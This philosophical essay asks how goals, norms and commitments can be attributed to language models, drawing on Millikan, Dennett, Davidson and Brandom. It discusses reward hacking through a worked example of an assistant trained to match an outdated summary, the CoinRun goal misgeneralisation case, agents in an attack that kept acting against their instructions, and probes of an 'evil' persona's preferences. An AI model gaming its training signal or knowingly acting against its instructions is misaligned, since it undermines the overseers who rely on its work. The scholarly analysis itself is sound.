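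She can also add apologies to the options and give "apologising after taking the last apple" a higher number than "saying nothing". Her function will then predict that the polite guest apologises. It will make the same prediction about a guest who owes nobody an apology but finds the silence awkward.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between calling one outcome better than another, which bears directly only on what we should prefer, and calling an act wrong, which also bears on whom we should blame. A ranking can therefore recommend all the right acts without capturing everything we mean by calling the other acts wrong.

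E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a different criticism, that consequentialising gets the explanation backwards. They held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise, so their badness can't be what makes it wrong. Portmore replies that our reasons for doing something come from our reasons for preferring its outcome. Whoever is right, the surest way to construct a matching ranking is to find out which acts the moral theory permits and rank their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. This means no one could construct the function without already knowing what duty requires.

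We can also rewrite utilities as duties. For example, we can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by combining Kant's demand that we respect humanity with the assumption that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises happiness. So being able to rewrite duties as utilities doesn't show that utilities are more basic. Dreier concludes that two theories that agree about every possible act are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

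People who agree about which acts are right can still disagree about why they are right. A believer who thinks that God wants us to maximise happiness will recommend the same acts as a utilitarian. But if she became convinced that God wanted us to torture children, she, unlike the utilitarian, would have to say that torturing them was right.

There can still be good practical reasons to write duties as numbers. The philosopher Seth Lazar does so because it lets him use decision theory to work out what his own non-consequentialist theory implies when people don't know what their acts will lead to. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), S. Andrew Schroeder says that whether we *should* consequentialise a theory is a more important question than whether we can.

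### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up trying to capture everything people care about in one function. They recommend aligning each AI system with the norms of its role, and they want the people affected to negotiate those norms and agree on them.

They accept that a reward function is good enough for narrow jobs. Someone buying groceries can usually say how much extra she would pay for better quality. But a person choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may prefer neither, without being indifferent between them. Preferences also change, and a general assistant that tries to satisfy a person's current preferences might manipulate her later ones.

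*Humanity Compatible* (Wright 2023) illustrates another danger with a patient who refuses a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows it would be good for him. An assistant that models him as pursuing his preferences over his whole life may conclude that he really wants the treatment and push him into it. Wright thinks the assistant should treat him as giving in to fear, respect his decision, and only then help him with the fear.

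Much of what developers call preference data already consists of judgements against a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people comparing two chatbot answers typically judge something specific, such as which one follows the instructions better. A vegetarian can judge which of two roast beef recipes is better without wanting anyone to cook it. A reward model trained on such judgements measures how well an answer fulfils the request, so it may be a poor guide to what she wants in the rest of her life.

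In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) accuse AI researchers of "objectionably reductive analyses of normative concepts" and want machines that can assess for themselves which ends are good. Role norms require less, because they can apply to an assistant that can't judge whether those norms are good.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly describes values and good judgement, but it also contains a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. These constraints limit what Claude itself may do, but don't give it the goal of stopping others from doing the same things. Claude is therefore in the same position as Abe, and no ranking shared by all agents could express these constraints. But Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint at once by refusing,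 so they can't produce the dilemmas Brown discusses.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, settles conflicts between instructions by authority. OpenAI's rules outrank the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's instructions outrank the user's. If a tutoring company tells the model to give only hints, the model should not give a pupil the full answer, however much the pupil wants it. Skalse and Abate's result implies that no weighted sum of the parties' wishes reproduces this strict order of priority. A reward could still make perfect compliance the best policy, but it might wrongly rank two models that both complied imperfectly.

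### Who sets the norms, and how vague are they?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to agree on the norms, but in these two cases the companies decided what to write. The documents can still set norms, just as a bank can write its dress code without asking anyone, but it is doubtful that they express the norms of the role rather than the developer's wishes. People with very different values may also have no norms they can agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that society needs many AI systems with different norms, rather than one system that suits everybody. This works well for a school tutor and a legal researcher, whose jobs are fairly specific, but it helps less with a general assistant that serves people on both sides of a moral dispute.

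Role norms are also vague. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer was "helpful" or "honest", and writing more rules won't fully settle the disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned roughly how people use such words, but doubt that the models can reliably reason with them over many steps. They suggest combining the models with formal logics of duty and argument, which could check whether a conclusion follows from norms people have already accepted.

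Writing an obligation as a utility function can make it more precise, but only after somebody has decided what the options are. If a developer assigns −1,000 to misleading a user, she still has to decide whether a true answer that leaves out an important fact is misleading, and choosing a different number wouldn't help her do that.

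## Can design, training or interpretation set the standard for a goal?

A role norm for an AI system depends on people deciding what the system should do. But a heart can fail even though nobody decided what it should do. Some philosophers therefore base the difference between success and failure on a system's history, or on the best interpretation of its behaviour, instead of on a community's commitments.

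### What a thing is for

Ruth Millikan argued in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a thing's *proper function* is the effect its ancestors had that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, not by making noise, and those animals had offspring with similar hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function, which is why we call it defective. Failure can even be normal, since hardly any sperm perform their function of fertilising an egg.

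An account based on dispositions struggles to explain how someone could be disposed to make a mistake. Millikan's account can, because it makes a thing's function depend on its past rather than on what it would do now. The drawback is that two systems could be exactly alike today and have different functions. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of him. On Millikan's account, the copy's heart would have no function, because nothing selected it. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of the accounts assistant (the numbers that determine its answers), the result would behave just like the assistant but couldn't malfunction.

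In *The father, the son, and the daughter*, Millikan traces both her view and Brandom's to Wilfrid Sellars and Wittgenstein. Both views imply that representation requires a function or "attitude", but Brandom derives the norms of language from social practice.

### Is training a kind of selection?

Reinforcement learning scores a language model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This resembles learning by trial and error, which Millikan counts as a source of functions alongside natural selection. The model has a disposition trained this way because similar behaviour scored well in the past.

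The earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human text, is less like selection. For each token, an algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would have made the right prediction more likely. No variants compete or reproduce, so the only "ancestors" of a part of the network are its own earlier versions. Still, the part may be there because it improved the predictions, which is most of what Millikan's definition requires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including *teleosemantic* theories such as Millikan's, which explain what an inner state represents by its function.

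If training does confer functions, they may not be the ones the developers intended. Suppose the developers of the accounts assistant want correct figures but, to save money, score it with a program that gives a point whenever its answer matches the summary. The summary is current for 950 of the 1,000 training questions and out of date for the other 50.

| What the assistant does | Summary current (950 questions) | Summary out of date (50 questions) | Points |
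| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the summary | Right answer, 1 point each | Wrong answer, 1 point each | 1,000 |
| Checks the invoices | Right answer, 1 point each | Right answer, no points | 950 |

Training will favour reading the summary because the resulting answers match the summary, whether or not they are correct. Training therefore gives the assistant the function of matching the summary. By that standard, an assistant that checked the invoices and gave the right figure when the summary was out of date would be malfunctioning.

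The developers would say it was working well, and Millikan can accommodate this too, because she allows that artefacts can get functions from what their makers intend. The first corkscrew was for opening bottles even though it had no ancestors. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly appeals to design intentions to argue that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false even if its use of names isn't connected to the chains of human communication that link our names to people. But the assistant now has one function from its makers and another from its training, and the account gives no way to decide which is its goal.

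The history of selection or training can sometimes settle what a behaviour is for when the behaviour alone does not. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves. Millikan holds that the snap is for catching food, because catching food kept the frog's ancestors alive and catching other specks did not. The CoinRun agent likewise ran right because doing so had led it to coins in training, so by the same reasoning its running is for reaching the coin, and it fails when it runs past one. But for predicting where the agent will go next, it is more accurate to assume that it will head for the right-hand wall than for the coin.

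On Millikan's account, an observer attributes the wrong goal if the effect he names isn't the one that explains why the disposition survived, even if his attribution predicts the system perfectly.

Millikan, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor try to specify, without using words such as "means" or "about", conditions that are enough for a state to represent something. Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, describes this as trying to make "intentional soup out of nonintentional bones", and recognises that it is closer to engineering than to translation. His argument that norms can't be translated into facts about behaviour therefore doesn't refute it.

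David Papineau, who accepts a teleosemantic theory himself, makes a better objection. He points out that his knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone. A function gives us a standard for sorting performances into successes and failures, but whether anyone should meet that standard is a further question. Brandom could add that when the function comes from the makers' intentions, those intentions already include an answer, because on his view an intention is a commitment. When the function comes only from training, he would say that we assume a norm as soon as we move from "the assistant didn't do what training selected for" to "the assistant did something wrong".

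### Advice for reaching an end

Papineau thinks the further question has an ordinary answer. In his half of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999), he argues that norms for forming beliefs are advice about how to reach the truth, like advice to tune your car if you want it to go fast. In his view, nothing about truth itself obliges anyone to pursue it, and the "ought" comes from a person's desire for the truth or from a moral reason to value it.

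One of Papineau's examples is an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because the truth might upset him. Some philosophers hold that having a belief at all means being subject to norms of evidence, so they have to say that the man violates such a norm, even if he has a good excuse. Papineau doubts that the man violates any norm, because the man doesn't want the truth and, if he can do nothing about cancer, a false belief about it won't spoil any of his plans.

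This lets Papineau say that we ought to judge that 1,000 plus 2 is 1,002 because that is a way of judging truly, whatever anybody is disposed to say. However, his answer assumes that we can say what "plus" means without mentioning norms, and he presents his argument as depending on such a theory of meaning. Brandom explains what a judgement means by the norms for reasoning with it, whereas Papineau derives the norms from what judgements mean and what people want. Kripke's sceptic can still ask which facts make "plus" mean addition and not quus.

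Papineau's order of explanation has the advantage of allowing a creature to have beliefs without following any norms. He thinks infants and many animals do, and finds it implausible to deny that they have beliefs merely because they can't criticise their own reasoning. By the same reasoning, a language model could have goals even if it couldn't recognise a norm.

If Papineau is right, norms of judgement raise no special problem. But he doesn't claim to have explained every "ought". The philosopher John Broome persuaded him to give up his view that "you ought to tune your car" follows simply from your wanting speed and tuning being necessary for it. Broome's point can be illustrated with a similar inference. Necessarily, if John is married, he has a spouse. John is married, but it doesn't follow that he *necessarily* has a spouse, because he could have stayed single. Likewise, the "ought"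 about the car applies only to the whole conditional, "you ought, if you want speed and tuning is the means, to tune". Papineau concedes that this "ought" still needs an explanation.

Broome's point applies to the accounts assistant, which can satisfy the conditional "if it wants accuracy, it should check the invoices" either by checking them or by ceasing to want accuracy. Brandom would say that the conditional already presupposes a norm, much as Ana's reasoning did when she said she preferred Bach. He and Papineau would still disagree about what makes that norm binding.

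Advice of this kind presupposes a goal, so it can't tell us what the goal is. For Papineau, "the assistant wants accuracy" is a factual claim about one of its inner states, which is false if that state represents something else. To find out what the state represents, he would use a theory like Millikan's, so he faces the same conflict between the training program and the developers' intention.

### Making sense of everything at once

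Dennett distinguishes the *intentional stance* from two other ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict what an alarm clock will do from its batteries and circuits. From the *design stance*, we assume it will ring at seven because it is an alarm clock set for seven. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have in its situation and assume that it will act on them. If this reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, Dennett thinks the system needs no particular inner state or history to count as having beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* quotes his claim that such a system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

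Dennett describes a chess programmer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was not written anywhere in the program's code, but it was useful for an opponent to know. Dennett holds that such a claim can be true, and that it is mistaken if a different attribution would predict the program's moves better.

Two attributions can also describe the same behavior equally well. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett describes a pattern as a way to record data more briefly, with some exceptions listed as noise. If the assistant reads the summary 80 times out of 100, and we treat the other 20 picks as random exceptions, recording which picks they were takes about 72 bits. Suppose a second rule, that the assistant puts speed first except on tax questions, leaves only ten exceptions. Recording those takes about 47 bits. If stating the tax clause takes another 25, the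 two descriptions are equally short, but different picks count as lapses under each. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which description is right. That would not help the two employees decide whether the assistant had made a mistake on a particular tax return.

Davidson and Lewis give the interpreter more evidence by including speech. Davidson imagines an interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language and has to work out what her sentences mean, what she believes and what she wants. The interpreter can't settle any of these before the others. When the assistant says "accuracy before speed" and then reads the summary, we can't infer that it wants speed until we know whether it thinks the summary is accurate. Davidson's method starts with an agent's preferences about which sentences are true, applies Jeffrey's decision theory to get probabilities and utilities from them,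 and then uses those to work out what the sentences mean.

Any sentence can mean anything if we attribute strange enough beliefs to the speaker. Davidson therefore adds a *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as mostly right and coherent. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks which beliefs, desires and meanings we should attribute to a man called Karl if we know every physical fact about him. He chooses the set that best satisfies several principles together. For example, Karl should mostly believe and want what someone with his life history ought to believe and want, and his actions should make sense given those beliefs and desires. Lewis later added a preference for natural categories over contrived ones, which favours "plus" over "quus".

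These principles supply the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs. They can also lead to a conclusion that neither employee reached. If the assistant keeps noting in its chain of thought that the summary was updated this morning, the best interpretation may be that it values accuracy but overestimates how reliable the summary is. Its error would then be a false belief, which better information would correct. The employee who said that it valued speed would be wrong about its goal, because another interpretation makes better sense of its words and actions together.

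Brandom could easily find norms in these theories. Dennett asks what a system *ought* to believe, and Lewis asks what Karl ought to want. As Papineau reads Davidson, beliefs are states that ought to arise from certain evidence and lead to certain choices. Davidson would have agreed that interpretation relies on standards of rationality. Lewis could try to replace "ought" with a fixed list of rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions, but someone would still have to explain why this list, rather than an anti-rational one, identifies Karl's goals.

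Papineau instead objects that basic norms are redundant. If someone wants accuracy and thinks that checking the invoices is the way to get it, ordinary advice is already to check them. If having that desire and belief also means being subject to a basic norm to check them, there are two norms where one would be enough. Davidson could reply that the duplication is harmless, because the basic norm helps to explain what wanting is, while the ordinary advice is about how to get what one wants.

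### Interpreting language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this approach to chatbots. They begin by defending the view that language models are cultural technologies, like printing presses, and that the new sentences they produce inherit their meaning from human text. The problem is that models sometimes seem to use a new name to refer to something new. No human author has used the name, so it can't have inherited its reference in the usual way. If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it could have given the name a reference itself.

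*Interpretationism* makes this fairly easy to accept, because it holds that a system has such attitudes if and only if they explain its behaviour well. The behaviour as a whole must show the right patterns, but no particular part of the network has to correspond to each attitude. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that meeting it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

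DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the approach attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. An interpretationist can reply that simple systems have only a few simple attitudes. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, compares chatbots with people, who normally converse for reasons, such as wanting to know something and believing that the other person knows it. An interpreter may need much less to explain a chatbot's replies. If "it wants to give a suitable reply" predicts the sentence about accuracy as well as "it wants accurate accounts" does, the sentence is weak evidence of the second desire.

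Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would exclude the sentence altogether. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, an interpreter of the accounts assistant can use only its choices as evidence. But Davidson would reject the order of their argument because, on his view, no one can settle what the assistant intends before interpreting its words.

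An interpreter can also look inside a model. *AI Wellbeing* considers language agents that keep a *memory stream*, a written record that is fed back to the language model. An agent's desires might be the sentences in that record that begin "You desire that". An interpretationist would look instead at what the agent does, such as planning a Valentine's Day party. Suppose somebody adds "You desire that the party fails" to the record, and the agent carries on sending invitations. A theory that identifies desires with the written sentences implies that the agent now wants the party to fail, but an interpretationist would say that the added sentence is false.

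*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes *thought logging*, which would examine an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour to keep a running record of what it believes and wants. In an example reported by The Decoder, an entry for a chess program lists the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers accepts that a complete log is impossible in practice because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but a log could cover those active at the time.

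A log like this would be very useful for the accounts assistant, because developers could use it to tell a desire for speed from a false belief about the summary. But they would also need to know when an entry was wrong. If an entry read "Goal: give correct figures" and the assistant kept matching an outdated summary, Millikan would check the entry against what training had rewarded, and Lewis would check it against everything the assistant said and did. The designers have to choose one of these tests before they can calibrate the instrument, so they can't use it to make that choice.

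### Who interprets the interpreter?

Brandom agrees with Dennett that we talk about beliefs and desires to make sense of agents in the light of reasons. But he objects, as Roden explains in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, that only a being with thoughts can interpret. If the assistant has goals because the staff interpret it as having them, we can ask why the staff have goals. If the answer is that somebody else interprets them, we can ask the same about that person. Brandom concludes that frogs and maze-running robots have goals only in a *derived* sense, which depends on the people who interpret them, and that someone must have thoughts in an *original* sense. In his view, communities have thoughts in the original sense if their members keep score of one another's commitments.

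Roden argues that Brandom ends up relying on an interpreter too. Brandom accepts that creatures with language evolved from creatures without it, so he has to describe how the first norms arose among animals that could do no more than respond reliably to things. His example is a ticket-taker who opens a door for people who hand over a ticket. But his behavior is consistent with the rule that ticket-holders may enter, the rule that anyone may, and even the rule that nobody may, if he is breaking it. This is the gerrymandering problem again, and we can't solve it by supposing that he *thinks* ticket-holders are entitled to enter, since thought is what we were trying to explain.

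Joseph Heath suggested that norms arise when one creature expects another to punish it for certain acts, the other does so, and their behaviour settles into a pattern. Roden, following Hattiangadi, replies that expecting punishment is already a thought. Brandom could instead say that a practice contains whatever norm we, or an ideal interpreter, would find in it, but he would then hold the position he criticised Dennett for. Roden concludes only that interpretationism explains very little until somebody says what an interpreter is, not that it is false.

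Roden also concludes that nobody can know in advance that every possible agent must take part in a practice of giving reasons. He imagines machines that could alter any detail of their own structure. They might have no use for describing themselves in terms of beliefs and desires, because such descriptions would be too coarse to predict the effects of each alteration. This shows less than Roden wants, since Brandom could deny that such machines had goals at all. But Brandom would need an argument that didn't already assume his own account of goals.

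*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) offers him a solution, which is to accept that behaviour never determines exactly one norm but hold that it can determine a norm closely enough. If the ticket-taker turns away people without tickets, we can reject the rule that anyone may enter. If others scold the ticket-taker for letting in a friend without one, we can reject more rules. Some strange rules will always remain, such as one that changes in the year 3000, but we may have ruled out enough to say that some entries are mistakes. Dennett treats patterns similarly.

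The essay cites a similar idea in Brandom's discussion of judges in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019). A judge has to follow earlier rulings but also decides what they imply for a new case, and later judges can reject her reading. On this view, the law becomes more definite as judges apply it, although each presents her decision as what the law already required.

This is a plausible description of law, but it removes much of the contrast with Dennett, because both philosophers now accept some indeterminacy and rely on someone's judgement about which pattern matters. The remaining difference is in the interpreter's position. An engineer at another company could use the intentional stance to predict what the accounts assistant will do, and would be accountable only for whether the predictions came true. A judge is also accountable to other judges, who can tell her that she has misread the law even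 if she predicted every ruling correctly.

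## Can a language model undertake a commitment?

A judge's reading of the law can be wrong because other judges hold her to earlier rulings and she accepts that those rulings bind her. If the colleague is right that the accounts assistant is failing to live up to its value, then the assistant's statement that it puts accuracy before speed must have bound it in a similar way.

On Brandom's account, a language model that felt nothing could still have commitments, provided it could take part in giving and asking for reasons. In his 2018 lectures, he mentions the "prospects of artificial sapience" in machines that aren't sentient, where *sapience* is the kind of understanding that requires concepts and *sentience* is the ability to feel.

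### How scorekeeping works

According to Brandom, to understand a claim we need to know what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and which other claims it rules out. Suppose the assistant says that a supplier called Northgate billed the firm £4,200 in March. If this is a claim at all, it commits the assistant to saying that the bill was over £4,000. An invoice for £4,200 would entitle the assistant to make it, and it rules out the claim that Northgate sent no bill that month.

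A scorekeeper records all this for each speaker and updates the record during the conversation. If an employee discovers that the invoice was for £2,400, she no longer treats the assistant as entitled to its figure of £4,200, but the assistant is still committed to that figure until it withdraws the claim. If she relied on the figure when she told her manager that the firm had overspent in March, her entitlement to that claim is now in doubt too.

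What follows from a claim depends on what else is true, so two people can keep different scores for the same speaker. Muhammad illustrates this in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* with Brandom's example of a red berry. Suppose Ana says that the berries on a bush are red and, thinking they are raspberries, concludes that they are ripe. Ben knows that they are blackberries, which are red before they ripen. He needs one entry for what Ana would accept, that the berries are ripe, and another for what her claim really implies, that they are unripe. He uses the first to predict whether she will pick them and the second to decide whether to eat any.

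### What models can do

On Brandom's account, a participant must draw consequences from claims, recognise when claims are incompatible, defend or withdraw a claim when someone challenges it, and keep score on others and itself.

Describing something, unlike merely labelling it, requires the ability to draw consequences from the description. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but it can't connect "smoky" with any other claim, such as that something is burning. A model meets this requirement if it can draw a claim's consequences for cases that nobody has mentioned. Current language models do this routinely, although they make mistakes.

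In November 2025, Muhammad tested how Claude Sonnet responds to challenges. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can give "genuine comfort". It also listed risks, such as dependency, and recommended regulation over a ban.

Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude drew some consequences from these terms, since it now called for stronger regulation. It still opposed a ban, arguing that social media and dating apps raise similar worries and governments regulate those. Muhammad objects that an appeal to free choice carries less weight if companies manipulate lonely people into using a product, and Claude never revised its appeal to free choice.

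In his last prompt, Muhammad told Claude that long-term studies had found that AI companions make people more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude replied that such evidence would "directly contradict" the benefits it had described and would make a ban easier to defend. But it kept writing "if the data showed", and it never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how it would revise its view than at revising it.

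This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from a single conversation. Also, a person who hears about unnamed studies doesn't have to believe them, and can reasonably say what would follow *if* they were right. Brandom thinks AI researchers should pay more attention to the difference between asserting a claim and using it as part of a longer one, for example after "if". Claude's answer respected that difference. A better test would use evidence that the model can check, and would continue after the model says it withdraws a claim. If the assistant admits that Northgate's bill was £2,400 but then uses £4,200 in the quarterly total, it hasn't withdrawn the £4,200 figure.

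The transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face are more worrying because they record real actions. The agents often recognised that their actions conflicted with their instructions, but very rarely stopped.

A speaker should also claim no more than she is entitled to. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's account to argue that overclaiming matters because readers treat the claim as settled and build further conclusions on it. It proposes separate labels for how strongly a text states its claims and how well it supports them, so that researchers can measure the gap. They can measure it without deciding whether a model has undertaken a commitment, because overclaiming misleads readers either way.

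To keep score on others, a model would have to track both what a user believes and what the user's words imply, as Ben did with the berries. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) cites research by Ashery and colleagues showing that models can at least coordinate, since conventions emerged among them as they interacted. A shared convention isn't yet a norm, but researchers could test whether the models treat it as one by checking whether they correct a newcomer who breaks it, and whether they withdraw the correction if the newcomer had a good excuse.

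There is more evidence about how models track themselves. Fenoglio reviews studies in which models partly succeed at estimating what they know and predicting what they would do. Models trained to behave in a particular way can sometimes describe that behaviour. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether its self-reports changed. He found some introspective awareness, but it was very unreliable. Even a perfect self-report would be only part of keeping score. An assistant that has promised to check the invoices may correctly predict "I will read the summary", and so know its own disposition, but still not treat its promise as a reason to do anything else.

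### Is it a matter of position?

Better results on these tests wouldn't persuade Fenoglio. He argues that models produce sentences which people then treat as claims, and that three features of these exchanges keep all the norms on the human side:

- Only people enforce standards of correctness.
- Only people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on a model's output.
- An output counts as a move in a conversation only if a person takes it up.

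Under Fenoglio's "positional" test, a speaker can undertake a commitment only if they belong to a practice whose members assess one another and they bear the consequences of losing an entitlement. Behaviour alone can't show this, just as a spectator in court can follow the evidence better than any juror and still have no vote. In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) agrees that sophisticated behaviour isn't enough, because models lack the necessary normative standing. Sambrotta also discusses a proposal to treat their outputs as a separate category, "degenerate speech acts".

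Fenoglio is right that ability and position are different, but his three features don't separate models from people as clearly as he thinks. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline was accountable, as Fenoglio would expect. But an airline can also be liable for what a human clerk tells a passenger, and the clerk has still made a claim that someone can ask her to withdraw.

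The assistant can also correct the people who use it. If an employee types £2,400 and the assistant points out that the invoice is for £4,200, the assistant has applied a standard to her. Fenoglio could reply that the correction counts only because the employee accepts it. But Ana also decides whether to accept Ben's corrections. To treat the two cases differently, Fenoglio has to assume that Ben is already a participant and the assistant isn't, which is what his argument was meant to show.

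He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position. A firm could start now by requiring staff to answer the assistant's objections before they pay a bill and by suspending the assistant's authority to approve payments after it makes repeated errors. Losing that authority would be a penalty of the kind Brandom allows, because it changes what the assistant is entitled to do and doesn't have to hurt.

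Such rules wouldn't be enough by themselves. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, but the pigs couldn't answer the charge. A participant needs both a position and the abilities to fill it, so evidence about what models can do is relevant even if Fenoglio is right that it can't settle the matter.

### Can training supply the norms?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give a more favourable reading. They propose Brandom's *inferentialism*, the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, as a theory of what language models' sentences mean. This lets them avoid Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that the sentences are meaningless without the right intentions. Brandom explains meaning through norms for using language, so Arai and Tsugawa can stay neutral about whether models have minds.

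They still need a source for the norms, and they point to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the raters' choices between answers. For each choice, training reduces the quantity

−ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here r_w is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r_l is the score of the other one. If the scores are equal, the quantity is about 0.69. It falls to about 0.29 if the preferred answer scores ln 3 higher, because the reward model then assigns a 75% probability to the rater's choosing that answer. A second stage of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

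Raters apply norms when they judge one answer better than another, so Arai and Tsugawa are right that norms enter the process. Training then turns the raters' scores into dispositions. If the raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, training will make the model give it, and the model can't challenge their verdict. This feedback resembles the beatings outside the hut, which change what people do without settling what they ought to do.

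Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, and they acknowledge that Brandom's account is in tension with how models process language. Their proposal is most plausible as an account of what the assistant's sentences mean. The sentence "Northgate billed us £4,200" can have its usual implications when the assistant writes it, whether or not the assistant is answerable for them.

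In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has said anything, and treats the answer as dependent on the theoretical framework one uses. This may be the best way to handle the word "say", but it doesn't help the two employees, because the colleague's complaint requires a commitment, not just a meaningful sentence.

### Holding oneself to a commitment

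Other people can hold a speaker to a commitment, and the speaker can also hold herself to it. The employee holds the assistant to its word when she quotes it and demands a correction. The assistant would hold itself to its word if, without being reminded, it treated what it had said as a reason to act and a lapse as something to put right.

An experiment could look for the second kind of behaviour. Suppose the assistant writes at the start of a conversation that it will check the invoice for any bill over £10,000, and an employee later asks about a bill for £12,000. The assistant might check the invoice even if it hadn't written this, so the firm can rerun the conversation without the opening statement and see whether the assistant checks less often.

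The firm should also try a version in which a *different* assistant made the statement. Another assistant's promise shouldn't commit this one, just as Ana's preference for Bach doesn't commit her sister. If both versions have the same effect, the assistant is responding to any sentence about checking invoices, whoever wrote it. A successful result would be a good reason to treat the assistant as a participant, although a behaviourist could describe it as one more disposition and Brandom wouldn't claim that it defined commitment.

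Muhammad considers the objection that people often fail such tests too, since they forget what they said and respond to awkward evidence with vague remarks about nuance. He replies that other people can hold a person to what she said earlier, and to any revision she makes. In his view, nothing binds Claude in this way, because readers supply most of the continuity between its answers.

### Who would be bound?

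Muhammad's reply raises the question of what "Claude" refers to. It could refer to the model's weights, but the same weights can produce thousands of conversations at once. If the assistant tells one employee that it will always check invoices and another that it will always use the summary, the weights would have two incompatible commitments, and neither conversation would show the conflict.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity that is narrower than a model and tied to the memory of a conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. That is a fair objection to a theory of minds, but it matters less here because commitments in Brandom's sense don't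 depend on feelings.

A conversation can plausibly hold the commitments made within it, because the user can look back at what the assistant said and challenge it. But those commitments end with the conversation. If the assistant made its 100 picks in 100 separate conversations and stated its priorities in only one of them, at most one pick could have broken the commitment. The colleague needs something that lasts longer. The firm could store the assistant's commitments where the assistant has to read them in every later conversation, much as a new treasurer inherits the contracts her predecessor signed.

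A *persona*, the character a model adopts, could also last from one conversation to the next. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how personas affect a model's preferences. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. They trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

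The researchers trained this probe on the default assistant and then applied it to other personas, including an evil one whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated negatively with that persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was 0.24. This is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but for every persona, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the persona's utilities than the assistant's utilities did.

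Gilg and colleagues also compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on similar topics. In Gemma, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average under the default assistant and 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A similar probe on a separate text encoder scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal.

They then changed Gemma's internal activity directly, by adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other. Across six personas, this moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%. The personas therefore seem to share some mechanism for marking which option they prefer, even though they prefer different things.

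Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences shared by all of a model's personas and found no clear sign of any. Such preferences might have belonged to the single agent that some people think underlies the personas. The result counts against attributing the assistant's preferences to the weights, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated pattern.

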